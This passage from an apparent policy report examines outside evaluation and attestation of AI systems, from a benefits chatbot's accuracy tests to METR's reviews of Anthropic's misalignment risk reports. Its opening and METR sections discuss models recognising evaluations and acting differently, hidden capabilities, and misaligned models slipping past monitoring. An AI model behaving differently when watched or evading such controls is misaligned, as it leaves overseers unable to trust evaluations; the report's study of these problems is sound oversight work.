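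There is fairly strong evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it covers, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the model's internal activity. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model had reason to think that a high score might delay its release. It still answered correctly, but 52% of its reasoning traces showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none when it had no reason to expect a delay.

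There is less agreement on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

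For the chatbot, test recognition probably matters less than the other problems. Recognising a test won't help a model give the correct income limit if it never learned it. Recognition could matter more for tone, caution and even-handedness. The laboratory can reduce the risk by using claimants' real wording and by reading the reasoning traces if the developer will share them. The traces can't rule out recognition, since a model can recognise a test without writing about it. The best check is to have specialists grade a sample of real conversations after launch. If the error rate is clearly higher there than in the test, the test was unrepresentative for some reason, and the agency should rely on the rate from the conversations.

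### When a result goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and to withdraw the finding automatically if any of those conditions no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated monitoring and a new review after any major change.

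Since the reseller may not notice a change that it should report under GSA's clause, the laboratory can ask the chatbot the same few questions every week and watch for a sudden shift in the answers. Both companies will soon have those questions in their logs, so the answers can help detect a change but can't be used to score the chatbot.

### Researchers nobody invited

Some of the people best placed to find faults in the chatbot will never have a contract with the agency. A legal aid office, for example, might test it with 50 questions its clients have asked. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers responded by choosing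 safer subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Because people with bad intentions could claim to be researchers, they suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for accounts, or that companies could offer a proper appeal. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice.

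US law only partly protects researchers who test AI systems. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against exempting AI research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. The office didn't think the researchers' usual methods broke the ban, and it found that the obstacle was instead the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the office's view of those methods. It adds that existing protections mostly cover research into security flaws, so they may not protect someone looking for discrimination or wrong answers. The Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research has the same gap, according to a lawyer at the bug-reporting company HackerOne cited in CyberScoop's *HackerOne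 rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

HackerOne (2026) published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to relax restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. It applies only to systems they own or control, so even if the reseller adopted it, the legal aid office would still have no promise from the developer.

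The agency should get both companies to agree in writing not to sue or suspend anyone who tests the chatbot in good faith without accessing other people's data. It should also publish an address for reporting flaws and a date after which researchers may disclose them. Anthropic's policy, according to CyberScoop, asks researchers to coordinate the timing of disclosure. Such coordination is fair for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense when the chatbot gives a wrong income limit, because claimants are better off knowing about the error at once.

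### A minimum for the chatbot

The laboratory needs at least this much access:

1. The chatbot exactly as claimants will use it, through an automated connection, for 20 business days before launch.
2. The reseller's instructions, the filter settings and the stored benefit rules.
3. Logs that show which model version gave each answer and which rules it consulted.
4. The developer's bias tests and methods, and a named person at each company who will answer questions.
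5. After launch, a random sample of real conversations without names.

An outside evaluation doesn't need the model's weights. If Spanish answers are worse and neither the instructions nor the stored rules explain why, the agency can ask the developer to run a specific analysis under the laboratory's supervision.

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Before launch | 300 held-out questions in each language, five times each, with extra questions on survivors' benefits |
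| Every week | 20 fixed questions, as an alarm for unannounced changes |
| Every month | 100 real conversations, graded by specialists |
| Every quarter | 100 new questions in each language, enough to catch a large decline but not a small one |
| New model version | The whole launch test with new questions, while the old version still serves claimants |
| New instructions or filters | 100 new questions in each language, before the change goes live |
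| Changed benefit rule | Every question the rule affects, on the day it takes effect |
| Credible report of a harmful answer | The same question and close variants, within a week |

If the developer retires the old version before the laboratory finishes testing the new one, the agency should send eligibility questions to caseworkers until the results are in.

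## When a third party's attestation can be believed

When the laboratory finishes its tests, it sends the agency a signed letter. The head of claimant services has to read the whole letter to judge whether it deserves his trust, but he will probably turn to the last paragraph, find the word "complies" and approve the launch.

### Reading the letter line by line

A reader can check most of an attestation without knowing anything about language models.

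| Line | What the reader should find | What should worry the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | A named person and organisation, with any other income from the developer, reseller or agency | A logo |
| Addressee | The agency | Only the reseller |
| System | The chatbot, with its model version, instructions and benefit rules | The name of a product range |
| Criteria | A document the reader can get, with pass marks | "Best practice" |
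| Dates | When the tests took place and when the conclusion lapses | Only the date of signature |
| Work | How many questions, how many attempts, who graded them | "A rigorous assessment" |
| Exclusions | What the signer did not test or could not see | Nothing |
| Findings | A result for each criterion, with figures | One overall verdict |

It is easy to overlook whom an attestation report is addressed to. Under the PCAOB's attestation standard, an accountant must sometimes restrict a report to named readers, for example when only those readers can see the criteria. A reseller may still include a restricted report in its bid, and the accountant has no duty to control where the client sends it. In that case, the agency receiving the bid should ask for a letter addressed to itself.

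The PCAOB also treats what evaluators observe or measure themselves as more persuasive than what somebody tells them, and says that evidence from outside a company gives more assurance than evidence from inside it. An evaluator who interviewed the reseller's engineers and read their test results therefore has much weaker evidence than one who put 300 questions to the chatbot.

An honest laboratory will nearly always have to exclude something from its attestation. The PCAOB says an accountant should generally give no opinion or withdraw if the client or the company under examination significantly restricts the work. So the agency should not accept a letter that gives an unqualified pass if the reseller refused to let the laboratory test in Spanish.

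### Examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

American accountants do three kinds of attestation work, which differ mainly in how much checking the accountant does before signing. The definitions below come from the AICPA's standards, as summarised in GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, part of the Yellow Book.

| | Examination | Review | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Enough evidence to support an opinion, including inspection and testing | Mostly questions to staff and a check that the figures look plausible | Only the steps the parties agreed on |
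| Assurance | Reasonable (high, but not absolute) | Limited | None |
| Result | "In our opinion, the chatbot meets the criteria" | "We are not aware of any changes needed to meet the criteria" | "We asked 300 questions and 291 answers matched the key" |

In a review, the evaluator reports only whether they became aware of any problems. A report of no problems is easy to mistake for a pass, but an evaluator who did little work would have noticed few problems. GAO does not let auditors use a review to report on compliance with laws, regulations or contracts, so a "review of compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles" would not meet its standards.

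Agreed-upon procedures suit some jobs well, even though they look like the weakest choice. An agency that wants somebody to rerun its own test every quarter and count the errors needs an accurate count more than an opinion. The agency then has to decide for itself whether the test was good enough. GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements* warns that neither a review nor an agreed-upon procedures engagement involves enough work to support recommendations, and that another type of engagement may better suit whoever requested the work.

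If the AICPA adopts its proposed revisions to these standards, they will apply to work that begins on or after 15 June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). Accountants doing a review would still not have to obtain evidence that the information they use is accurate and complete, as Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains.

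These professional rules apply to accountants, so a testing laboratory can call a few hours' work an "examination" without breaking them. The agency's contract should therefore describe the work it wants as well as name the level of assurance.

### Whether the Unbiased AI Principles can serve as criteria

The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter on purchasing policy, describes truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles that agencies must enforce when they buy language models. Someone has to decide what counts as a violation before anyone can enforce these principles or attest to compliance with them.

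The PCAOB requires criteria to be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. To be measurable, they must be precise enough that competent people using them would ordinarily get much the same result. If they are too vague, the accountant should refuse the job and may not offer a review instead. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, sets out an international version that similarly requires consistent results.

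Truth-seeking comes fairly close to passing, because two specialists using the same rulebook should nearly always agree on whether the chatbot stated the income limit correctly. OMB set no passing score, though, so the agency has to set one. "Objectivity" and "scientific inquiry" would be much harder to grade.

A third party can't credibly attest to ideological neutrality as the principle is written. Grok did well on Anthropic's paired prompts, but Americans in a large survey saw models from xAI, its maker, as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. Both groups of researchers were competent, but they measured different things because "neutral" can be read in more than one way. The principle also covers developers' intentions, which evaluators can't determine from a chatbot's answers.

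Accountants can attest every year that company accounts are "presented fairly", which sounds as vague as neutrality, because a large body of accounting rules settles what "fairly" means in most cases. Nobody has written equivalent rules for neutrality.

The agency can write a small part of it. For example, it could require that the chatbot's refusal rates for the two sides differ by no more than two percentage points on 200 matched pairs of questions about benefit policy, and that graders who don't know the test's purpose rate the answers equally helpful within a stated margin. The refusal rule alone would be incomplete, since a chatbot can answer both sides and still slant every answer. The PCAOB accepts that one subject can have several suitable sets of criteria. In its example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by resolved complaints and another by repeat purchases.

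The laboratory could then attest that the chatbot passed the agency's test of matched questions. It should not call the chatbot "ideologically neutral", because the laboratory has no criteria for neutrality.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The reseller may instead offer a certificate that the developer meets ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. ISO (2023) describes it as a management system standard, which means that an organisation following it sets up policies and procedures for AI, checks whether they work and improves them. ISO says the standard does this "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

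A developer can hold a genuine certificate even if its model gives widows the wrong income limit for survivors' benefits. The certifier checks whether the company has a process for finding and correcting mistakes, and does not have to test the model's answers about those benefits.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover a single department, and a new firm may be able to get one before it is fully operating, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The consortium also notes that no widely adopted standard fully addresses changes in a model's performance after retraining, which are one of the agency's main concerns.

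Certifiers know that customers misread these certificates. NQA, a certification company, forbids clients from putting its marks on products or packaging, or using them in any way that suggests NQA has certified a product.

ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers themselves. ISO (2025) calls their work a third-party activity and adds AI requirements to an older standard for certifiers of management systems. The final draft, which ISO (2025) circulated before publication, contains these:

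- Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- They may not carry out a client's internal audits, and may not get round the ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment".
- They need insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover.
- The audit team needs knowledge of AI, the relevant law and the client's business. A team can pool this knowledge, so one person need not have all of it.

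These rules are sensible, and the US accreditation body ANAB lists the standard among its documents for certifiers in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. The rules make it more likely that the developer has the management system described on the certificate. That gives the agency some reassurance, because a company with orderly records is more likely to notice a change in its model and tell its customers. Certifying the chatbot itself would require a separate product scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, with criteria for what the chatbot must do.

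### How much a pass should change the agency's mind

Suppose 70% of chatbots like this one comply with the agency's criteria. A sound evaluator passes 95% of the compliant ones and wrongly passes 20% of the others. A lenient evaluator passes 99% of the compliant ones and 95% of the others. Out of 1,000 chatbots, they would produce these results:

| | Sound evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
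| Compliant chatbots passed | 665 of 700 | 693 of 700 |
| Non-compliant chatbots passed | 60 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| All passes | 725 | 978 |
| Share of passes that comply | 92% | 71% |

The last row is the probability that a chatbot complies, given that it passed. For the sound evaluator:

(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 0.92

A pass from the lenient evaluator raises the agency's confidence that a system complies only from 70% to 71%, so the agency has paid for almost no information. The lenient firm could still truthfully advertise that it passes 99% of compliant systems, more than its rival does. Buyers need to know how often an evaluator passes systems that should fail, but evaluators seldom publish that rate.

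The starting figure also matters a lot. If only 30% of chatbots comply, a pass from the sound evaluator raises the probability of compliance to 67%, which is lower than the agency's confidence in the first example before it hired an evaluator.

Vendors can weaken a sound evaluation by hiring several evaluators and showing the agency only a pass. If a reseller can hire up to three sound evaluators in turn, and their mistakes are unrelated, a non-compliant chatbot gets at least one pass 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and the probability of compliance after a pass falls from 92% to 83%. New York's employers could similarly withhold bad audits. The agency should require the reseller to disclose every evaluation it commissioned, including unfinished ones.

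A 20% rate of false passes can occur without any dishonesty. Suppose the pass mark is 98% and the laboratory asks 300 questions once each, so a chatbot can make up to six mistakes and still pass. A chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time would still pass about 20% of tests by luck, while one that is wrong 1% of the time would pass about 97%. Asking more questions would distinguish the two more reliably.

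These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for AI evaluators. An agency could roughly estimate a laboratory's detection rate by planting a few wrong benefit rules in a test copy of the chatbot and seeing whether the laboratory finds them. A laboratory that has never failed a client may have excellent clients, but it should be able to show which problems it made them fix.

### Self-attestation and outside assessment in federal security

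Federal buyers have already tried several ways of checking suppliers' computer security, from a signed form to an inspection by accredited assessors.

After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, NIST wrote a framework of secure software development practices. OMB then told agencies to collect vendors' attestations that they had followed NIST's guidance, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts. The government approved a common attestation form in March 2024, and vendors filed it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

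OMB withdrew its secure software attestation requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. OMB also complained that the policy failed to address insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs (Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026)). Agencies may still use the attestation form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers, who may now face different demands from different agencies.

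Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that the form was much of a burden. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework anyway. He says his group's main complaint was that the form covered only part of the framework.

"Unproven" is a fairer criticism of the attestation form than "burdensome". The form was easy to sign for careful companies, and also for careless ones that expected nobody to check. In January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of attestations against evidence, but President Trump cancelled that part of the order in June. The government therefore gave up on the form without finding out how often the attestations were false.

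Under FedRAMP, cloud companies that want to sell to federal agencies have traditionally needed a security assessment, usually from an accredited outside assessor that the company hires and pays. The assessor tests the service and writes a report, but a government official reviews the report and decides whether to authorise the service. This is a useful safeguard because the assessor, who may want repeat business from the company, can't grant the approval.

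The process is expensive and slow. GAO reported in 2024 that agencies' and companies' estimates of their authorisation costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and the traditional route often took a year or more. GSA began testing a faster, more automated version in 2025.

Assessors can also be deceived. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with hiding a cloud platform's security faults from outside assessors, partly by telling colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. Whether or not the allegations are true, a reseller could mislead a laboratory in the same way with a demonstration copy of the chatbot.

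The Defense Department long let contractors assess their own protection of sensitive information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme keeps self-assessment for the least sensitive work. At the next level, which covers 110 security requirements, some contractors may still assess themselves, while others need an accredited outside assessor every three years. A senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

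MorseCorp, a Massachusetts contractor, is the best-documented example of why the Defense Department wanted outside assessors. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a security score of 104 in 2021, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In 2022 an outside consultant put the score at −142. The company didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025.

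This case shows that a self-assessment and an outside assessment can differ widely even when both use the same published checklist, though one case can't show how often contractors exaggerate. A chatbot vendor grading itself on "neutrality" could overrate itself far more easily.

The Defense Department estimated that at this level a small company would spend about $37,000 on a self-assessment and its yearly affirmations, and nearly $105,000 if it used an outside assessor. Those figures exclude the cost of fixing any problems. The department announced the programme in 2019, rewrote it in 2021 and did not start putting it into contracts until November 2025, with wider use of outside assessments scheduled for a year later.

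For AI, an agency could reasonably mix these methods. A signed statement from the reseller is enough for minor facts, such as where the servers are. An outside test is justified for the error rate on eligibility answers, because a false statement about that rate would harm claimants, who would have difficulty discovering it.

### Liability for false attestations

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against lying to get government money. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or causes another person to submit one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as lying. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any money recovered.

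Suppose the reseller signs a statement that the chatbot answers 98% of Spanish questions correctly, though its own tests found 90%, and then sends monthly invoices for a $2 million order. If the whole order were worthless to the agency, the reseller could owe $6 million plus a penalty for every invoice.

This threat adds the most credibility when the evaluator isn't independent. A consultancy paid by the reseller has a commercial reason to write a favorable report, but the prospect of triple damages discourages both companies from producing a false one. Any of their employees who has seen the real figures can also profit by reporting them. In the earlier calculation, the law would lower the rate of false passes. If fear of a lawsuit cut the lenient evaluator's rate from 95% to 60%, a pass would raise the probability of compliance to 79% instead of 71%.

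Even formally independent evaluators can end up paying to settle claims over their work. In 2018, Deloitte paid $149.5 million to settle potential False Claims Act liability over its audits of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a mortgage lender that collapsed after a major fraud. The government alleged that the audits fell well short of professional standards and that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had relied on them. The settlement did not establish that Deloitte was liable.

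The law has several gaps, though:

- It doesn't reach honest incompetence. A laboratory that asks easy questions and reports the answers accurately has made no false statement.
- Vague wording protects the signer. A court can test "98% of answers were correct" against the records, but it would struggle with "we consider the chatbot unbiased".
- The false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay. OMB's advice to mark the AI requirements as material helps, but the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label does not settle the question. If the agency learns that the chatbot fails and keeps paying, the reseller can argue that accuracy never mattered much.
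- Cases take years, and any damages go to the government and the whistleblower. The widow who never applied gets nothing from them.

The agency should therefore treat liability as a supplement to testing. It can make the threat of liability more useful by having the reseller sign a statement containing specific numbers and by acting on bad results.

### The allegations against Delve

Companies that store customers' data often show buyers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls. Demand for these reports has grown quickly, and software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence and speed up the work.

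In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused one of them, Delve, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a further claim that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The original post, by deepdelver in *Delve*, links to a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. It also alleges that Delve hosted public pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

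Delve denied the allegations, saying that it provides automation software and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports. If so, the main question is how well the auditors did their work, because a buyer who trusts a SOC 2 report is trusting the accountant who signed it. IANS points out that if the reports were flawed, the companies that relied on them could face legal consequences.

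Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a risk that firms will produce SOC 2 work with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, though it doesn't mention Delve. The AICPA, which publishes the journal, treats such work as failing professional standards. It told the accountants who inspect other firms that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may compare about five files from different partners.

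The benefits agency can do the same before it hires a laboratory. It should ask for three of the laboratory's past reports, with clients' names removed if necessary. Some standard wording is normal and even helpful. But if the laboratory listed the same risks for a benefits chatbot, a tax assistant and a tool that summarises news, it probably didn't think much about any of the three systems.

According to a Journal of Accountancy podcast summary, the AICPA reminds buyers that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report contains an accountant's opinion, often with exceptions, and a buyer who only checks that the report exists will miss those exceptions.

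### Two attestations for the chatbot

Suppose the reseller includes this letter in its bid:

> Following a comprehensive independent review, we are pleased to confirm that the Benefits Assistant is accurate, unbiased and fully aligned with federal AI requirements. The underlying model comes from an ISO/IEC 42001 certified developer.
>
> The Assurance Team, on behalf of the reseller

The agency's inspector general commissions another letter, which arrives in March:

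> To the Inspector General: We examined the benefits chatbot, release 4.2, with the model version, instructions and benefit rules listed in Annex A. The agency's published standard of 15 January requires a score of at least 98% correct in each language.
>
> From 8 February to 5 March we asked 300 unpublished questions in English and 300 in Spanish, five times each. Two benefits specialists graded the answers without knowing the developer's results.
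>
> In our opinion, the chatbot met the standard in English (98.9%, margin of error 1 point) and did not meet it in Spanish (95.1%, margin of error 2 points). Most Spanish errors concerned survivors' benefits.
>
> We did not test political neutrality or other languages. The developer declined to show us its bias tests, which we did not need for this opinion. You chose and paid us, and we have no other income from the agency, the reseller or the developer. This opinion lapses if anything in Annex A changes.
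>
> Signed by the director of the laboratory

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Reseller's letter | Inspector general's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has no stake in the result | Lenient findings, as in Gujarat's pollution audits | Fails: the signer acts for the reseller | Meets it |
| The signer identifies the exact system | A report on the model that passes for a report on the chatbot | Fails: no version | Meets it |
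| The criteria are measurable, and public before the test | A verdict that nobody can check | Fails: "unbiased", "aligned" | Meets it |
| The evaluator gathers its own evidence | Rubber-stamped paperwork | Fails: no description of the work | Meets it |
| The signer lists what it left out | Readers who take silence for a pass | Fails | Meets it |
| The buyer sees unfavourable results | Vendors who show only the audits they like | Fails: the reseller chose what to send | Meets it: the laboratory reports to the buyer |
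| The conclusion has an end date or trigger | An old pass on a changed model | Fails | Meets it |
| A false statement would cost the signer something | Careless or dishonest signatures | Weak: little in it is specific enough to disprove | Stronger: the records can confirm or contradict the figures |

The reseller's letter should barely change the agency's opinion of the chatbot, even if every word is sincere. The sentence about ISO/IEC 42001 may well be true, but the agency can't learn anything from it about the answers claimants will get.

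The inspector general's letter is better evidence, though it is less welcome to the head of claimant services. The laboratory didn't test neutrality, so he still has to satisfy OMB's memo some other way. He could launch the chatbot in English and send Spanish speakers to caseworkers. Spanish speakers would then wait longer than everyone else for an answer, so the reseller should have a firm deadline for fixing the Spanish version.

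## Outside review of the most advanced models

The agency's laboratory could judge the chatbot because it could read the answers and compare them with the benefit rules. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether a developer's newest model might do catastrophic harm, perhaps while the company is using it internally, because most of the evidence is in the company's own logs, training records and unreleased models.

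METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has published several attempts to answer that question. It reviewed Anthropic repeatedly in 2026, and the terms of its reviews changed a good deal between October and November.

### The claim METR reviewed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models between February and July. One part covered *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic judged this risk to be low, whereas its previous report had called it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

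Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims, which give three main kinds of reassurance:

- **Weakness.** The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- **Good behaviour.** Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little expected harm.
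- **Barriers.** Monitoring, code review and other controls would probably stop a misaligned model before it caused a catastrophe.

Anthropic also listed ways it might be wrong, for instance if its models recognise tests more often than it believes. It included Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not third-party review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

### METR's access and terms

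METR published its response in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". In November METR published a study of a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it had much better access:

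| | October review | November study |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report, test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers |
| Who controlled the conclusions | METR, but Anthropic could veto publication | METR |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part of the review | Any information that was not already public |
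| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Financial conflicts of interest are a smaller problem here than in most audits. METR relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

The veto is a bigger problem. Anthropic did not use it, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments. But readers would never learn of a review that a company had blocked, so a veto can leave the public with only favourable reviews, much as New York employers could withhold bad audits.

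### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

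This position is coherent. Suppose the reseller tells the agency that the chatbot has never wrongly turned a claimant away because its filters catch every mistake. The laboratory finds that the filters miss half of the mistakes, and that the chatbot has so far answered only questions about office hours. The reseller's conclusion is therefore true, but its argument is wrong. An official who read only the conclusion might let the chatbot answer questions about eligibility, and the filters would then fail to stop it from wrongly turning some claimants away.

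How long a conclusion stays valid also depends on the reason for it. If Anthropic's risk is low because its barriers work, the same barriers may keep the next model safe. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much damage, the conclusion may no longer hold after the next big improvement. A customer who sees "METR agrees that risk is low" in a sales presentation needs to know which model METR meant and why it agreed.

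In a similar review in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the small sample and the way the company framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

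In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR also agreed with the low rating but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR keeps agreeing with Anthropic, which is a fair reason for scepticism, and no outsider knows how often METR would miss a real danger. But it states its objections in enough detail for other researchers to argue with them. This makes its reviews more useful than a pass without explanation, even one from an evaluator with a longer record.

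### What the public could not see

The October review was published in full, but it drew on material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the risk report. That material included examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies usually defend redactions as a way to protect secrets, and they may well be sincere, but these redactions also gave anyone who read only the public report too favourable a view of the company.

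Anthropic withheld much more in November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its overall conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The team's main analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave 1.1 to 2.9 times.

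Readers can check very little of this, since the team's judgement also rested on internal evidence, which Anthropic removed. Brinsa also describes a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both versions are defensible, though a reader of the public one would probably have been less worried.

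Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make everyone less safe. But it also covers much ordinary commercial information, and Anthropic decided what to remove. A second outside evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the removed evidence without making any of it public.

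*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that third parties should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works with METR but was giving her own views. She thinks publication would let other developers copy safety methods that work, let scientists with no stake in going faster join the debate, and let outsiders tell good evaluators from friendly ones. She wrote this six weeks before METR published the study, which left out most of its best evidence.

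### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, no authority that Anthropic can't take back, and staff who are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff.

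GAO would call this a familiarity threat. A government auditor could reduce it by keeping people with close ties off the team, but that is harder in a field this small. Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing, but that is a much smaller power.

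Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, so it would have to justify its independence under GAO's rules.

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on any one developer by reviewing several at once. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents working inside all four companies over the same month. METR (2026) told its supporters that repeating such reviews at intervals looked much more promising than the usual practice of assessing each model when it goes on sale. This seems right, because a model can do harm inside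 a company for months before any customer sees it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want readers to be able to tell a light review from a deep one. Their proposal comes largely from AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage set up after leaving OpenAI to promote outside audits of AI companies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much work and access stand behind an audit:

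- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor sees some private information but mostly has to trust what the company supplies. This is roughly the best that outside evaluators do now.
- **AAL-2** adds more access and a closer look at how the company is run, so the auditor can confirm more of the company's statements for itself.
- **AAL-3** leaves much less room for a company to mislead the auditor about something important.
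- **AAL-4** is continuous checking that should catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor. It is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries.

The paper proposing the AAL scale recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels reliably. METR's October review probably falls short of AAL-1, since the reviewers read one document and tested nothing. The November study went well beyond it in some ways, although METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

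The levels would distinguish a week of testing from three months of investigation, both of which companies now call "external evaluation". They resemble accountants' levels of assurance, but also account for the possibility that the client may be lying.

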